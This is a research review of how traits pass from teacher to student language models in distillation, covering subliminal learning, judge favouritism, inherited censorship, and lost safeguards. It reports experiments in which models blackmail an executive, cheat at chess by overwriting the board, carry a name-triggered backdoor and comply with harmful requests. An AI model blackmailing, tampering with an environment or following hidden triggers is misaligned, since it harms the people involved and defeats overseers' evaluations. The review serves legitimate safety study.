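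$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii} - \bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right]$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that teacher $i$'s student wins when $j$ is the judge, and $\bar{W}_i$ is the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. If each judge gave its own student 62% of the wins and the rival student 38%, the score would be 24%.

With GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, the score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With Llama and Gemini, the scores were 16.4% and 21.9%. With GPT-4o and Llama, they were only −0.1% and 1.7%, so every large score in the main experiment involves Gemini. A judge can clearly favour its own student, but three judges are too few to establish how common this is.

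The judges did not seem to recognise their students, and when the researchers asked them to try, their accuracy was close to chance. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three teachers had taught a student was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their origin. Rewriting answers to neutralise style roughly halved the favouritism score for GPT and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%, and changing the format had nearly as large an effect. Favouritism grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no safe threshold, and was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

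A developer could respond by choosing a judge from another company, but a judge can be indirectly related to the teacher. The score was still 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series as the teachers. Students may also adopt their teacher's preferences when they act as judges. Shimabucoro and colleagues found that models agreed more often with the judgements of the model whose data they had trained on. This could be useful or harmful. Llama 2 7B agreed with human judges 4.6 points more often after learning from Mixtral, while Mixtral agreed with them 9.9 points less often after learning from Llama 2 7B.

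### Negative emotion, blackmail and censorship in open models

Google DeepMind studied inherited traits using its own Gemini models and training data. A follow-up tested whether similar effects appear in openly available models. In each experiment, a teacher answered the same 20,000 prompts, drawn from the mixture used to fine-tune Olmo 3, and a student from a different model family was trained on the answers with LoRA. The difference in families makes subliminal learning an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule it out. For the first trait, generating the answers cost about $3 and training the student cost about $30.

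That first trait was negative emotion. The teacher, Google's Gemma 3 27B, tends to express distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. To test the student, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a judge model picked the most negative remark in each of its turns and rated it from 0 to 10. Before training, the researcher had removed the 1,011 of 20,000 examples that a judge rated 1 or higher. The student still averaged 0.68, well above a control student that had learned from Llama 3.1 70B. Combining the verdicts of several judging runs removed nearly twice as many examples but lowered the average only to 0.63. At its worst the student wrote "I am losing my mind", but most of its negative remarks were mild, and its average was far below Gemma's.

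The student's negativity did not depend on believing it was Gemma. When the researcher removed every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names, a new student trained on the remaining answers no longer identified as Gemma but was just as negative. The difference from the control also remained after adjusting for answer length, which could have mattered because longer answers offer more chances to say something gloomy.

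The second trait was blackmail. In a contrived office scenario, an AI model that has been told to serve American interests learns of an executive's affair and could use it as leverage. Gemma 4 31B blackmailed the executive nearly every time. Qwen3.5-9B-Base, trained on Gemma's answers, did so in at most 1% of trials. Llama 3.2 3B did so in at most about 3%, but it was often incoherent in this scenario, so its low rate is weak evidence of its inclinations. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a much larger model that had already had chat training, rose from 4.7% to 26% after training on Gemma's answers, averaged over three training runs. Removing the 844 prompts that involved roleplay made no difference. Replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with answers from the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely blackmails, lowered the rate to 8.7%.

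The teacher in the censorship experiment was the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B. On 90 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs, it actively denied about 44% of the documented facts. The student, Llama 3.2 3B, denied about 1% before training. A classifier found only four China-related examples in the training data. When trained without those four, the student still denied about 35% of the facts.

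The researcher then added 660 prompts about China. The student's rate rose to 48% with Qwen's answers and fell to about 5% with answers from Gemma 3 27B, which is more honest on these subjects. A small amount of well-chosen data therefore had more effect than removing the few obvious examples. The source of the original 35% is less clear. Later experiments suggested that more general political material might be responsible, in which case the classifier covered too narrow a subject.

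### Students that did not become censored

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) got the opposite result in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, published in July. They work for CTGT, which sells finance models like those in the experiment and benefits if customers believe such models can learn from a Chinese teacher without becoming censored. But CTGT published its prompts, scoring instructions, code and models, so others can check the result.

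Each sensitive question about China is paired with one about a comparable event elsewhere. For example, the Great Leap Forward is paired with the Soviet famine in Ukraine, and a frozen bank in Henan with the seizure of deposits in Cyprus. Four judge models from different American companies scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100. Subtracting the score for the comparison question separates reluctance to discuss China from reluctance to discuss grim subjects in general. On 76 political pairs, the teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45 points higher on the Chinese question. The student, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, had a difference of 0.4 points before training and −1.4 after learning financial reasoning from DeepSeek. On all 152 pairs, including the economic ones, the student's difference stayed below 4 points, compared with 32 for the teacher.

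*R1dacted* (2025) provides independent evidence for the same conclusion. It collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censors and tested them on the six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 using about 800,000 examples. These models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the prompts. *R1dacted* then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus just 30 censored answers about Taiwan, and the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also became more likely to censor other subjects related to China, while its mathematics and science scores changed little.

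### Prompts, base models and amounts of data

| Teacher and student | Training data | Censorship in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B to Llama 3.2 3B | 20,000 general prompts, almost none about China | Denied about 35% of facts |
| DeepSeek R1 to six Qwen and Llama models | About 800,000 examples | 0.15–0.30% of sensitive prompts |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash to GPT-OSS-120B | Financial reasoning | No significant change |
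| DeepSeek R1 to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 censored answers | 95.5% of questions on Taiwan |

The amount of data cannot explain these results by itself, since 800,000 examples passed on almost nothing and 30 passed on nearly everything. The subject of the examples seems to matter more. Censored answers taught censorship directly, while questions about finance gave the teacher little occasion to censor anything. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation. Its teachers refused almost every request that contained a particular trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited broader characteristics but little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' logits inherited much more of it. A refusal that appears only when someone mentions Tiananmen Square resembles a triggered behaviour, and it may never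 appear in a set of mathematics problems.

In the first row of the table, the student became censored even though its training data contained almost nothing about China. This may be because the student, Llama 3.2 3B, was a base model with no settled way of answering political questions, and so generalised from Qwen's overall manner. GPT-OSS-120B already had its own habits, which training on finance may not have changed. But chat training doesn't always prevent this kind of transfer, because Gemma's tendency to blackmail passed into a chat-trained model and not into a base model. The base model may have lacked the skill to blackmail, as Google DeepMind suspected of Olmo 3.

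The studies also measured different things. *R1dacted* looked mainly for refusals and stock answers given without any reasoning, so a student that reasoned at length and then repeated a state-media claim could have passed as uncensored. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models often deflect political questions asked in Chinese, for instance by referring the user to official channels, and warns against relying on refusal rates alone. This warning applies less to CTGT's experiment, whose judges scored whole answers.

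A better test would train the same student on equal amounts of the same teacher's answers to different sets of prompts, then measure both refusals and false claims. Until then, the safest reading is that training on a narrow technical subject lowers the risk of inheriting censorship. That gives little assurance about a student trained on general conversation.

### Losing safeguards while gaining skills

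A student can also end up worse behaved than its teacher because it learns the teacher's skills without its safeguards. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that this can happen when the teacher is safe mainly because of separate filters around it, or because of responses that the training prompts never bring out.

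For example, a set of correct answers to mathematics problems contains no refusals, so a base model trained on it has none to copy. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) give two related reasons why a student may match its teacher's skill but be less truthful or make worse moral judgements. The training data may include few examples of the relevant behaviour, and a small student may use its limited capacity for the most common patterns.

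If the student already had safeguards, training can weaken them. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models of the same origin. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the chat models scored 80% for safety and the distilled reasoning models scored 20%. In a separate group of models, fine-tuned on written reasoning, the toxicity score rose from 18% to 42%, and it was nearly as high when the instructions explicitly prohibited toxic language. After seeing examples of how to protect private information, these models still revealed it in 83% of cases, compared with 22% for the chat models.

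A model that loses a safeguard can also refuse more often. The same fine-tuned models refused to answer 83% of harmless questions about right and wrong, up from less than 1%. They had become worse at distinguishing when to refuse, and a test that used only harmful requests would have missed this. The comparison between distilled and chat models also needs care, because a student that started from a base model may never have had the safeguards that its chat-trained counterpart has.

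The teacher does not necessarily cause such losses. Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six teacher-student pairs that Shimabucoro and colleagues tested. In two of the six, the model learned from its own output, so at least one model became more toxic without an outside teacher. The team suggests that fine-tuning on useful but safety-neutral material makes a model forget some of its safety training.

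Safety training after distillation can restore some of what was lost, depending on the method. When Tang and Yen fine-tuned their students on example responses from a safety dataset, the Qwen2.5 student of the unmodified teacher went from complying with 21% of harmful requests to complying with 60%. Training the students to prefer one response over another worked better, cutting compliance to 7%, but it left much of the inherited attitude in place. After this training, the student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 39% of the earlier dilemmas, compared with 52% for the student of the unmodified teacher.

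In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation of American models, as Kobie (2026) reports in *What is AI distillation?*. Their advisory is chiefly about the loss of restricted capabilities, but safeguards may also be lost in the copying. Someone who copies a model without permission has good reason to collect its most useful answers but little reason to collect its refusals, and cannot copy the filters that its developer runs separately. If the accusations are correct, the resulting models could have much of the originals' skill with fewer of their safeguards, unless the companies added new ones.

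### Chains of models

When each model trains on the last, a trait could fade or build up. Ma and colleagues use a fraction to measure how much of a skill passes, and the same measure gives a rough idea of which to expect. In the open-model experiments, the student closed about 0.79 of the gap between its original censorship rate and its teacher's, and about 0.22 of the gap for blackmail. If every generation started from a fresh copy of the same student and acquired the same fraction $r$ of the trait, $r^n$ of the trait would remain after $n$ generations. Three generations would leave about half of the censorship and 1% of the blackmail.

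Real chains are unlikely to be so regular, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists the persistence of traits over several distillations as a question for future research. The preference-leakage study by Li and colleagues includes one short chain, in which new Mistral models trained on answers from first-generation Mistral students instead of from the original teachers. As judges, the original teachers still favoured these second-generation students, with a score of 19.3% when the prompts were reused and 22.3% when they were new. The first generation had scored 23.6%, so the style that the judges liked had faded only slightly.

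A trait can grow stronger over generations if each model already has it and then trains on data that expresses it. Li and colleagues repeatedly had a model write biographies and then trained it on them, using prompts that contained no gender cues. The model's recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and the gap kept widening. Eventually the model became less accurate for everyone. Selection could have a similar effect if a developer uses a related model to choose the best candidate in each generation, because this may favor that model's own style.

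*Model collapse* is a different process. Xie and Hu describe it as the gradual deterioration of generative models that train on generated data. Their simple formula for the data in round $t$ is

$$D_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,D_0 + \lambda_t\,p_{\theta_t}$$

where $D_0$ is human data, $p_{\theta_t}$ is the current model's output and $\lambda_t$ is the synthetic share. Rare patterns are easily missed when a model generates a limited amount of text, so each round has fewer of them than the last. If there is no human data at all, an idealised model ends up always producing the same output, and the chance that a given output is the survivor equals its original probability. A behaviour that starts at 1% therefore has a 1% chance of taking over and a 99% chance of disappearing.

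Collapse of this kind happens by chance and always reduces the model's variety. An inherited trait, by contrast, can be harmless or even useful, can pass in a single generation, and can grow because training repeatedly pushes the model in one direction. The remedies may also differ. Keeping enough human data in the mixture helps prevent collapse, but the salary gap widened even though Li and colleagues added 3,600 real biographies in every round.

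## Traits that pass through unrelated data: the experiments

A teacher's answers about science or politics might reveal its attitudes in ways that a filter misses. To rule this out, researchers have the teacher write text unrelated to the trait, usually lists of numbers. Some traits pass to the student anyway. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, and many teams have since repeated and extended their experiment.

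### The number-sequence experiment

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) followed the original procedure closely:

1. The researchers take a chat model such as Qwen2.5-7B and add a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before every conversation. For owls it begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The model with this prompt is the teacher.
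2. They give the teacher a few random numbers and ask it to continue the sequence with up to ten more. They repeat this 30,000 times with different numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers keep 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on those replies, using LoRA and leaving out the prompt about owls. This copy is the student.
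5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings and count how often it names the owl.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that the original study's filter removed between 23% and 38% of the replies.

Training on numbers could change a model's favourite animal for reasons unrelated to the teacher's preference. The researchers therefore train a control student in the same way, on numbers that the same model generated without the special prompt. The difference between the two students can be large. When van der Weijden and colleagues used politicians instead of animals, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its replies, while the student whose teacher was prompted to love Trump named him in about 78%.

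Looking at the numbers does not reveal the preference. The same team trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's sequences from the control sequences, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the frequencies of the numbers seem to carry much of the signal, at least in very small models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's sequences with artificial ones built from those frequencies, and students of three 160-million-parameter models still showed 40% to 92% of the original transfer. Presumably each sequence contains too little of the signal to show which model wrote it, but thousands of sequences together contain enough to shift a student's preference.

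Traits can also pass through data other than numbers. Cloud's team used computer code and written reasoning. Van der Weijden and colleagues used chess moves, which had a similar but generally weaker effect. They also expected single-digit numbers to transfer traits less strongly than three-digit numbers, because there are fewer to choose from, but the single-digit numbers transferred them more strongly.

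*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes transfer without any text from the teacher. The student writes invented words or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scores them. The trait's effect on the students was small. Students with different judges mostly moved in the same direction, and this shared movement varied by 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the effect, so the team had to compare students in pairs to detect the effect.

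### Which models show the effect

The teacher and student normally have to start from the same base model for a trait to pass between them. In the original study, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. However, Tang and Yen's experiments with correct science and mathematics answers show that an attitude to harm can pass between model families when the training data is ordinary language.

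Traits do not always transfer even when the teacher and student share a base model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that the original study found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Nief, Fu and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, but not in Llama 3.1. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a strong effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Ministral 8B.

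Average effects can be small. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, measured the probability that a reply would begin with the teacher's favourite animal, averaged over the training run. Across five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, training on number sequences raised this probability by 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.03 points for control students. The increase was 9.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8 for Llama 3 8B, while Qwen2.5-1.5B showed no clear change.

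Results also vary by trait. In the reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues, Qwen students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals *less* often than the control student did. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested 16 animals and found no transfer for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, the same four animals they could not make the model prefer by adding a steering vector to its activations. A failed experiment may also reflect unsuitable training settings. Nief and colleagues produced a strong preference for eagles by using a higher LoRA rank than the original study, but the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

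Some of the affected students would be easy to notice. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured a particular animal, the Qwen students gave clean answers about their favourite animal only about half the time, down from 99%.

### Skills, a trigger and cheating at chess

A short prompt can make a model prefer owls, so the owl experiment cannot show whether more complicated traits can pass from teacher to student. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested four such traits in *Beyond Owls*. In each main experiment, the teacher and student came from the same Qwen model. Some students learned only from the teacher's text, while others learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely next tokens at each position.

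| Trait | Unrelated data | Training signal | Student | Teacher | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting an arbitrary numerical function | 250,000 word lists and 10,000 everyday answers | Probabilities | $R^2$ of 0.38 | $R^2$ of 0.92 | $R^2$ of 0.27 for a linear formula |
| Counting letters | 11,000 everyday answers | Text | 59.8% correct | 95.2% correct | 27.3% for the untrained model |
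| Answering in French after a female name | About 90,000 number sequences | Probabilities | 23.5% of such prompts | 95.5% of such prompts | 0% for other prompts |
| Cheating in a chess environment | 100,000 number sequences | Probabilities | 58.3% of games | Nearly all games | 10.9% for the untrained model |

The numerical function came from a tiny neural network with random weights, which turned four whole numbers into four others. No language model could have met it in pretraining, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered everyday instructions. The team removed digits and words connected with the task from the text, and removed the corresponding tokens from the probabilities. It scored each model by

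$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{average}}}$$

Here $E_{\text{model}}$ is the model's total squared error, and $E_{\text{average}}$ is the total squared error of a baseline that always predicts the mean of the correct answers. The baseline scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The best linear formula scored 0.27, so the student's 0.38 suggests that it had learned part of the function's nonlinearity.

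This is the most surprising result in the study, but also the least well supported. The team tried three random networks, and 0.38 is the best score. The other two students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly worse than the linear formulas for their networks. Training on text alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.00, although the student learned to answer with four whole numbers, which the untrained model did only 0.1% of the time.

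Letter counting is different because the untrained model could already do it to some extent, and the teacher's text was enough to pass on the skill. The student's accuracy rose to 44.1% when the team applied LoRA throughout the network and to 59.8% when it restricted LoRA to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. A control student trained on the unmodified model's answers stayed at 26.6%. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano reached 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training took Nemotron to 80.9%, which shows that it could learn to count letters, though not from another model's unrelated text.

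The team also tried to produce the same skill without a teacher. The best system prompt raised accuracy only to 29.8%. A steering vector optimised for the task reached 48.8%, but it failed every test with more than ten letters to count. The best student got 11.1% of those tests right, so it had learned something more general than this vector could reproduce.

The French experiment tested a backdoor. Its teacher answered in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The students trained only on number sequences, but they learned both the behaviour and its condition. They used French for 20.2% of prompts with female names that were not in the teacher's training data, and never for male names or prompts without names. The rate for these new female names ranged from 11.8% to 36.8% across the three students. The team had also strengthened the data's effect by keeping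 only the half of the teacher's sequences that were most characteristic of it. With a different teacher, training on text alone also worked, but it took 4.5 million sequences, and the student used French for 8.5% of the relevant prompts at the end of training.

In the chess experiment, the model plays an engine so strong that the model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. The team searched for a steering vector that made the teacher cheat and win, and the steered teacher won 90.6% of its games. Students trained on this teacher's numbers won 43.2%. Control students trained on numbers from the unsteered model, or from models with random steering vectors, cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so neither number training nor steering in general explains the result. The team tested each student on only 64 games, but the three students' rates were similar,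 at 50.0%, 62.5% and 62.5%.

Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as an existence proof and do not claim that such transfer is common in practice. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates subliminal learning on seven further tasks, which also suggests that the effect is not limited to favourite animals.

### How much of a trait passes

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the teacher's trait and measured how much of it the student acquired. Their trait was willingness to comply with harmful requests. They weakened the teacher's tendency to refuse by subtracting a direction from its activations, had it answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a student on the answers. They then tested both models on 100 harmful requests and calculated a transfer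 ratio, which resembles the fraction that Ma and colleagues use for skills but takes its baselines from the unsteered teacher and a control student:

$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{steered}} - S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{steered}} - T_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

where $T$ is the teacher's rate of compliance, $S$ is the student's, and the control student learned from the unsteered teacher.

| Steering strength | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
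|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| −0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| −0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| −0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| −0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

Llama 2 students stayed safe until the teacher complied with nearly everything, and then their ratio rose to between 0.25 and 0.32. Qwen students had no such threshold, and their ratio rose from 0.32 to 0.61. A developer therefore can't assume that a mild fault in the teacher will remain negligible in the student, or that a result for one model family will apply to another.

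The data in this experiment was only partly unrelated to the trait. König and colleagues removed broken answers but did not filter for signs of the trait. A teacher that has stopped refusing may sound slightly more compliant even when it answers harmless questions. But training on harmless questions cannot by itself explain the result, because the control students trained on the same prompts.

The ratios in *Beyond Owls* are similar. In letter counting and in cheating, the students closed about half of the gap between the untrained model and their teachers. In the French experiment, the students' rate was about a quarter of their teachers'.

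Broader misalignment can also pass from teacher to student. Askin and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B teachers give bad medical or sports advice, or bad critiques in those fields, until they gave coherent but misaligned answers to 83.3% of test prompts, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The teachers then responded to harmless prompts on many subjects, and the team removed any misaligned answers. Students trained on the remaining text gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time. The subject of the data evidently matters a great deal, even after filtering. When the team used mathematics problems instead, the rate was only 25.6%, even though the students saw more than six times as many examples in each pass through the data.

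A trait can also pass through several generations of models. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to mention owls in every reply to a set of questions about choosing an animal. Each copy generated number sequences, a fresh copy of the original model learned from them, and that student then generated the sequences for the next student. On average, the first generation of students mentioned owls in 55.6% of their replies and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model mentioned them in none of its 300 replies.

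After the first step, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate on average. The simple formula for chains of models, in which the same fraction passes every time, would have greatly underestimated how much of the trait remained. At 55.6% per generation, less than 1% would have been left after ten generations.

The team chose two of the teachers in these three chains because most of their replies passed the filter, so the chains aren't a random sample. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share of usable replies ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a fourth chain, the teacher mostly wrote words when asked for numbers, which left so little data that the trait did not reach the first student.

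### Related traits and opposite attitudes

A student can acquire something close to the teacher's trait instead of the trait itself. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities, and measured how each student's preference changed for all 30 options in the category. For a teacher with trait $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, they calculated

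$$\text{SL}(z, z') = \mathbb{E}_q \log \frac{p_{\text{student}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{base}}(z' \mid q)}$$

which is the average change in the answer's log-probability over ten questions $q$. Training on numbers from a teacher that loved emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". With a teacher that loved vermilion, "red" gained 10.89 relative to a control student, which corresponds to a probability more than 50,000 times as high, though from a very low starting point. "Vermilion" itself gained only 0.16.

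Across all the conditions that Zhao and Zhong tested, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of cases. The teacher's own trait still came first among the 30 in about 25% of cases, compared with the roughly 3% expected if transfer were random. Related traits also tended to rise together in every condition. A test for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss a change that a test for similar traits would find.

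Results were even less predictable when the teacher had two traits. When a teacher preferred two colours that the model represents in opposite ways, the student's preference for one colour rose and its preference for the other fell, relative to a control student, in 58% of pairs. The same split occurred in 22% of pairs when the model represents the two colours similarly.

A more serious complication is that a student may pick up the subject of a teacher's preference without the attitude toward it. Most experiments use only teachers that express love for something, so they cannot separate the two. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) added teachers that expressed hatred for the same thing, using Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that can also process images. When asked which animal it loves, the original model named a cat in 8% of its replies. Students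 of a cat-loving teacher did so in 42%, and students of a cat-hating teacher in 39%.

Students do pick up their teacher's attitude in some cases. Students of teachers that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of replies, compared with 3% for students of teachers that hated it. For owls the figures were 9% and 0%. When asked which animal it hates, one of the three students of the cat-hating teacher named cats in 60% of its replies, but the other two almost never did.

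The same pattern appeared when the team used its students to interpret prompts for an image generator. Students of both the cat-loving and the cat-hating teacher made the generator draw more cats. For prompts about a hated animal, the share of cat pictures rose by 25.2 percentage points with the cat-loving teacher's students and by 15.1 with the cat-hating teacher's. Favourite colours and art styles hardly affected the pictures.

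### What the results mean for hidden goals

In all of these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher its trait, and most chose a harmless preference that a single question can reveal. A hidden goal would be harder to detect and probably harder to transfer, because the student would need to acquire the goal's direction as well as its subject. The experiments with cats show that a student doesn't always acquire both. A student could, for example, become more likely to mention deception without acquiring a goal of deceiving anyone.

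The chess experiment comes closest to transferring a goal, because the students took a series of actions that led to a win. But the team tested them only in the environment where it had optimised the teacher. It did not check whether they would cheat at other tasks, find another method when the usual one was blocked, or stop cheating when winning no longer mattered. The results are therefore as consistent with a habit of tampering with this game as with a goal of winning. The untrained model already cheated in 10.9% of games, so training on the numbers may have strengthened an existing tendency instead of creating a new one. That would still concern developers, since a model may have other undesirable tendencies that training could strengthen.

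The French experiment is relevant to the common worry that a model with a hidden goal will behave well until a particular condition is met. The student models learned both a condition and the behaviour tied to it through numbers, and showed no sign of the behaviour when the condition was absent. An evaluator who used only male names would have found nothing wrong. But switching language after a name is much simpler than recognising a good opportunity to pursue a secret aim, and even the language switch passed only partially, under favourable circumstances.

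A student can keep a trait without showing it in a particular test, so failure to observe a trait is also weak evidence that it did not pass. Vo and colleagues trained their students with Qwen's default system prompt. When they removed that prompt for testing, the tenth-generation students did not mention owls in any of 180 replies, but the students' internal activations were still shifted in the direction associated with the owl-loving teachers. The team then took the average difference between each student's activations and the original model's and added it to the original model. With the strongest version of this change, the original model mentioned owls in 19% of its replies, also without the system prompt.

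These experiments don't show how likely a hidden goal is to pass in commercial training, where the data is more varied and the teacher's trait may be much weaker. Some common recipes do meet two of the conditions that favour transfer, because they combine specialist teachers that began as copies of the student and train the student on the teachers' probabilities instead of their text. Developers who train all the weights may face less risk than those who use LoRA, if Nief and colleagues' result with animal preferences also holds for more complex traits.

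## Why unrelated data carries traits, and which training choices matter

A model uses the same weights to continue a list of numbers and to name its favourite animal, so training a student to produce numbers more like its teacher's can also change the student's answers about animals. Cloud and colleagues proved that the first small adjustment cannot point away from the teacher if the two models started with the same weights. Later work has looked at what happens after that step, how the change in weights produces a trait, and which training settings make the effect stronger.

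### The first training step

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and suppose that acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by $\Delta$. Write $z(x;\theta)$ for a model's outputs on an input $x$, and $J(x)$ for the *Jacobian* at $\theta_0$, a table of how much each output changes for a small change in each weight. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the untrained student's by about

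$$z(x;\theta_0+\Delta) - z(x;\theta_0) \approx J(x)\,\Delta$$

The student's loss is half the average squared difference between the two models' outputs. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore moves the student's weights by

$$\delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\right]\Delta$$

where the average runs over the training inputs. The inner product of the two movements is

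$$\Delta^\top \delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert J(x)\,\Delta\rVert^2\right] \ge 0$$

An average of squares cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves towards the teacher if the trait changes the teacher's output, even slightly, on any of the training inputs. The inputs need not be related to the trait. Zhang and Chen (2026) give the result in this form in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* and stress that it holds only near the shared starting point. The result assumes that both movements are small and that the student takes a single step.

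Going from weights to behaviour takes another assumption, that the teacher acquired the trait through one small gradient step. In that case, $\Delta$ points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, and the student's step either strengthens the trait too or leaves it unchanged. The assumption fits a teacher trained for thousands of steps less well, and it doesn't fit a teacher that was only given a system prompt about owls, because the prompt doesn't change its weights. The theorem therefore applies to the standard number experiment, which uses such a prompt, only to the extent that some small change in the weights would have the same effect as the prompt.

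### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, $\theta = (\theta_1, \theta_2)$, and its output on a prompt $x$ is $\theta \cdot x = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$. It represents a request for numbers as $(1, 0)$ and a question about animals as $(1, 1)$. The teacher and student both start with weights $(0, 0)$. Learning the trait moves the teacher's weights to $(0.1, 0.1)$, which raises its output on the animal question from 0 to 0.2.

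On the number prompt, the teacher's output is 0.1 and the student's is 0. The student can close this gap only by changing $\theta_1$, because $\theta_2$ doesn't affect the number output. It ends up at $(0.1, 0)$, where it matches the teacher's number output and has an animal score of 0.1. The student has acquired half of the trait without seeing a question about animals, and more training on the same prompt would not increase its animal score.

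Now suppose a student from another model family represents the animal question as $(0, 1)$. It also ends up at $(0.1, 0)$, but its animal score is 0. The two students learned equally well from the same data. The trait passed to only one of them because only that student uses $\theta_1$ for both numbers and animals.

The theorem describes the direction in which the weights move, but an individual answer can still move the wrong way. For example, on a question represented as $(-1, 2)$, the teacher would score 0.1 and the first student −0.1. A similar effect might explain why van der Weijden and colleagues found that students of elephant-loving teachers named elephants less often than the control student did, though nobody has tested this.

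### From one step to many

Real training takes many steps, and the theorem doesn't cover the later ones. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested multi-step training on a small image classifier with one output for each of the ten handwritten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match its three spare outputs on images of random noise. Although the student was never trained on images of digits, it classified 55% of them correctly on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

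At every step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's update with the one that would have improved its digit recognition most. The two pointed in slightly similar directions on 78% of steps. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. When the researchers removed the shared component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before. This very weak alignment, repeated over many steps, evidently caused nearly all of the transfer.

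Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* for why such a weak pull adds up. They divide each change in the student's predictions into three parts. One part never points away from the teacher's training objective, and the other two come from the gradual drift of the weights and from interference between training examples. Those two can be much larger at any one step, but the team expects them to cancel out over time. The cancellation is plausible, but the derivation assumes it. In the team's version of the digit experiment, students that shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75% accuracy, while students with different starting weights reached 9.5%. Accuracy also stayed at chance when the student could change only the layer that produces the spare outputs, so the transfer must happen through the layers that both sets of outputs share.

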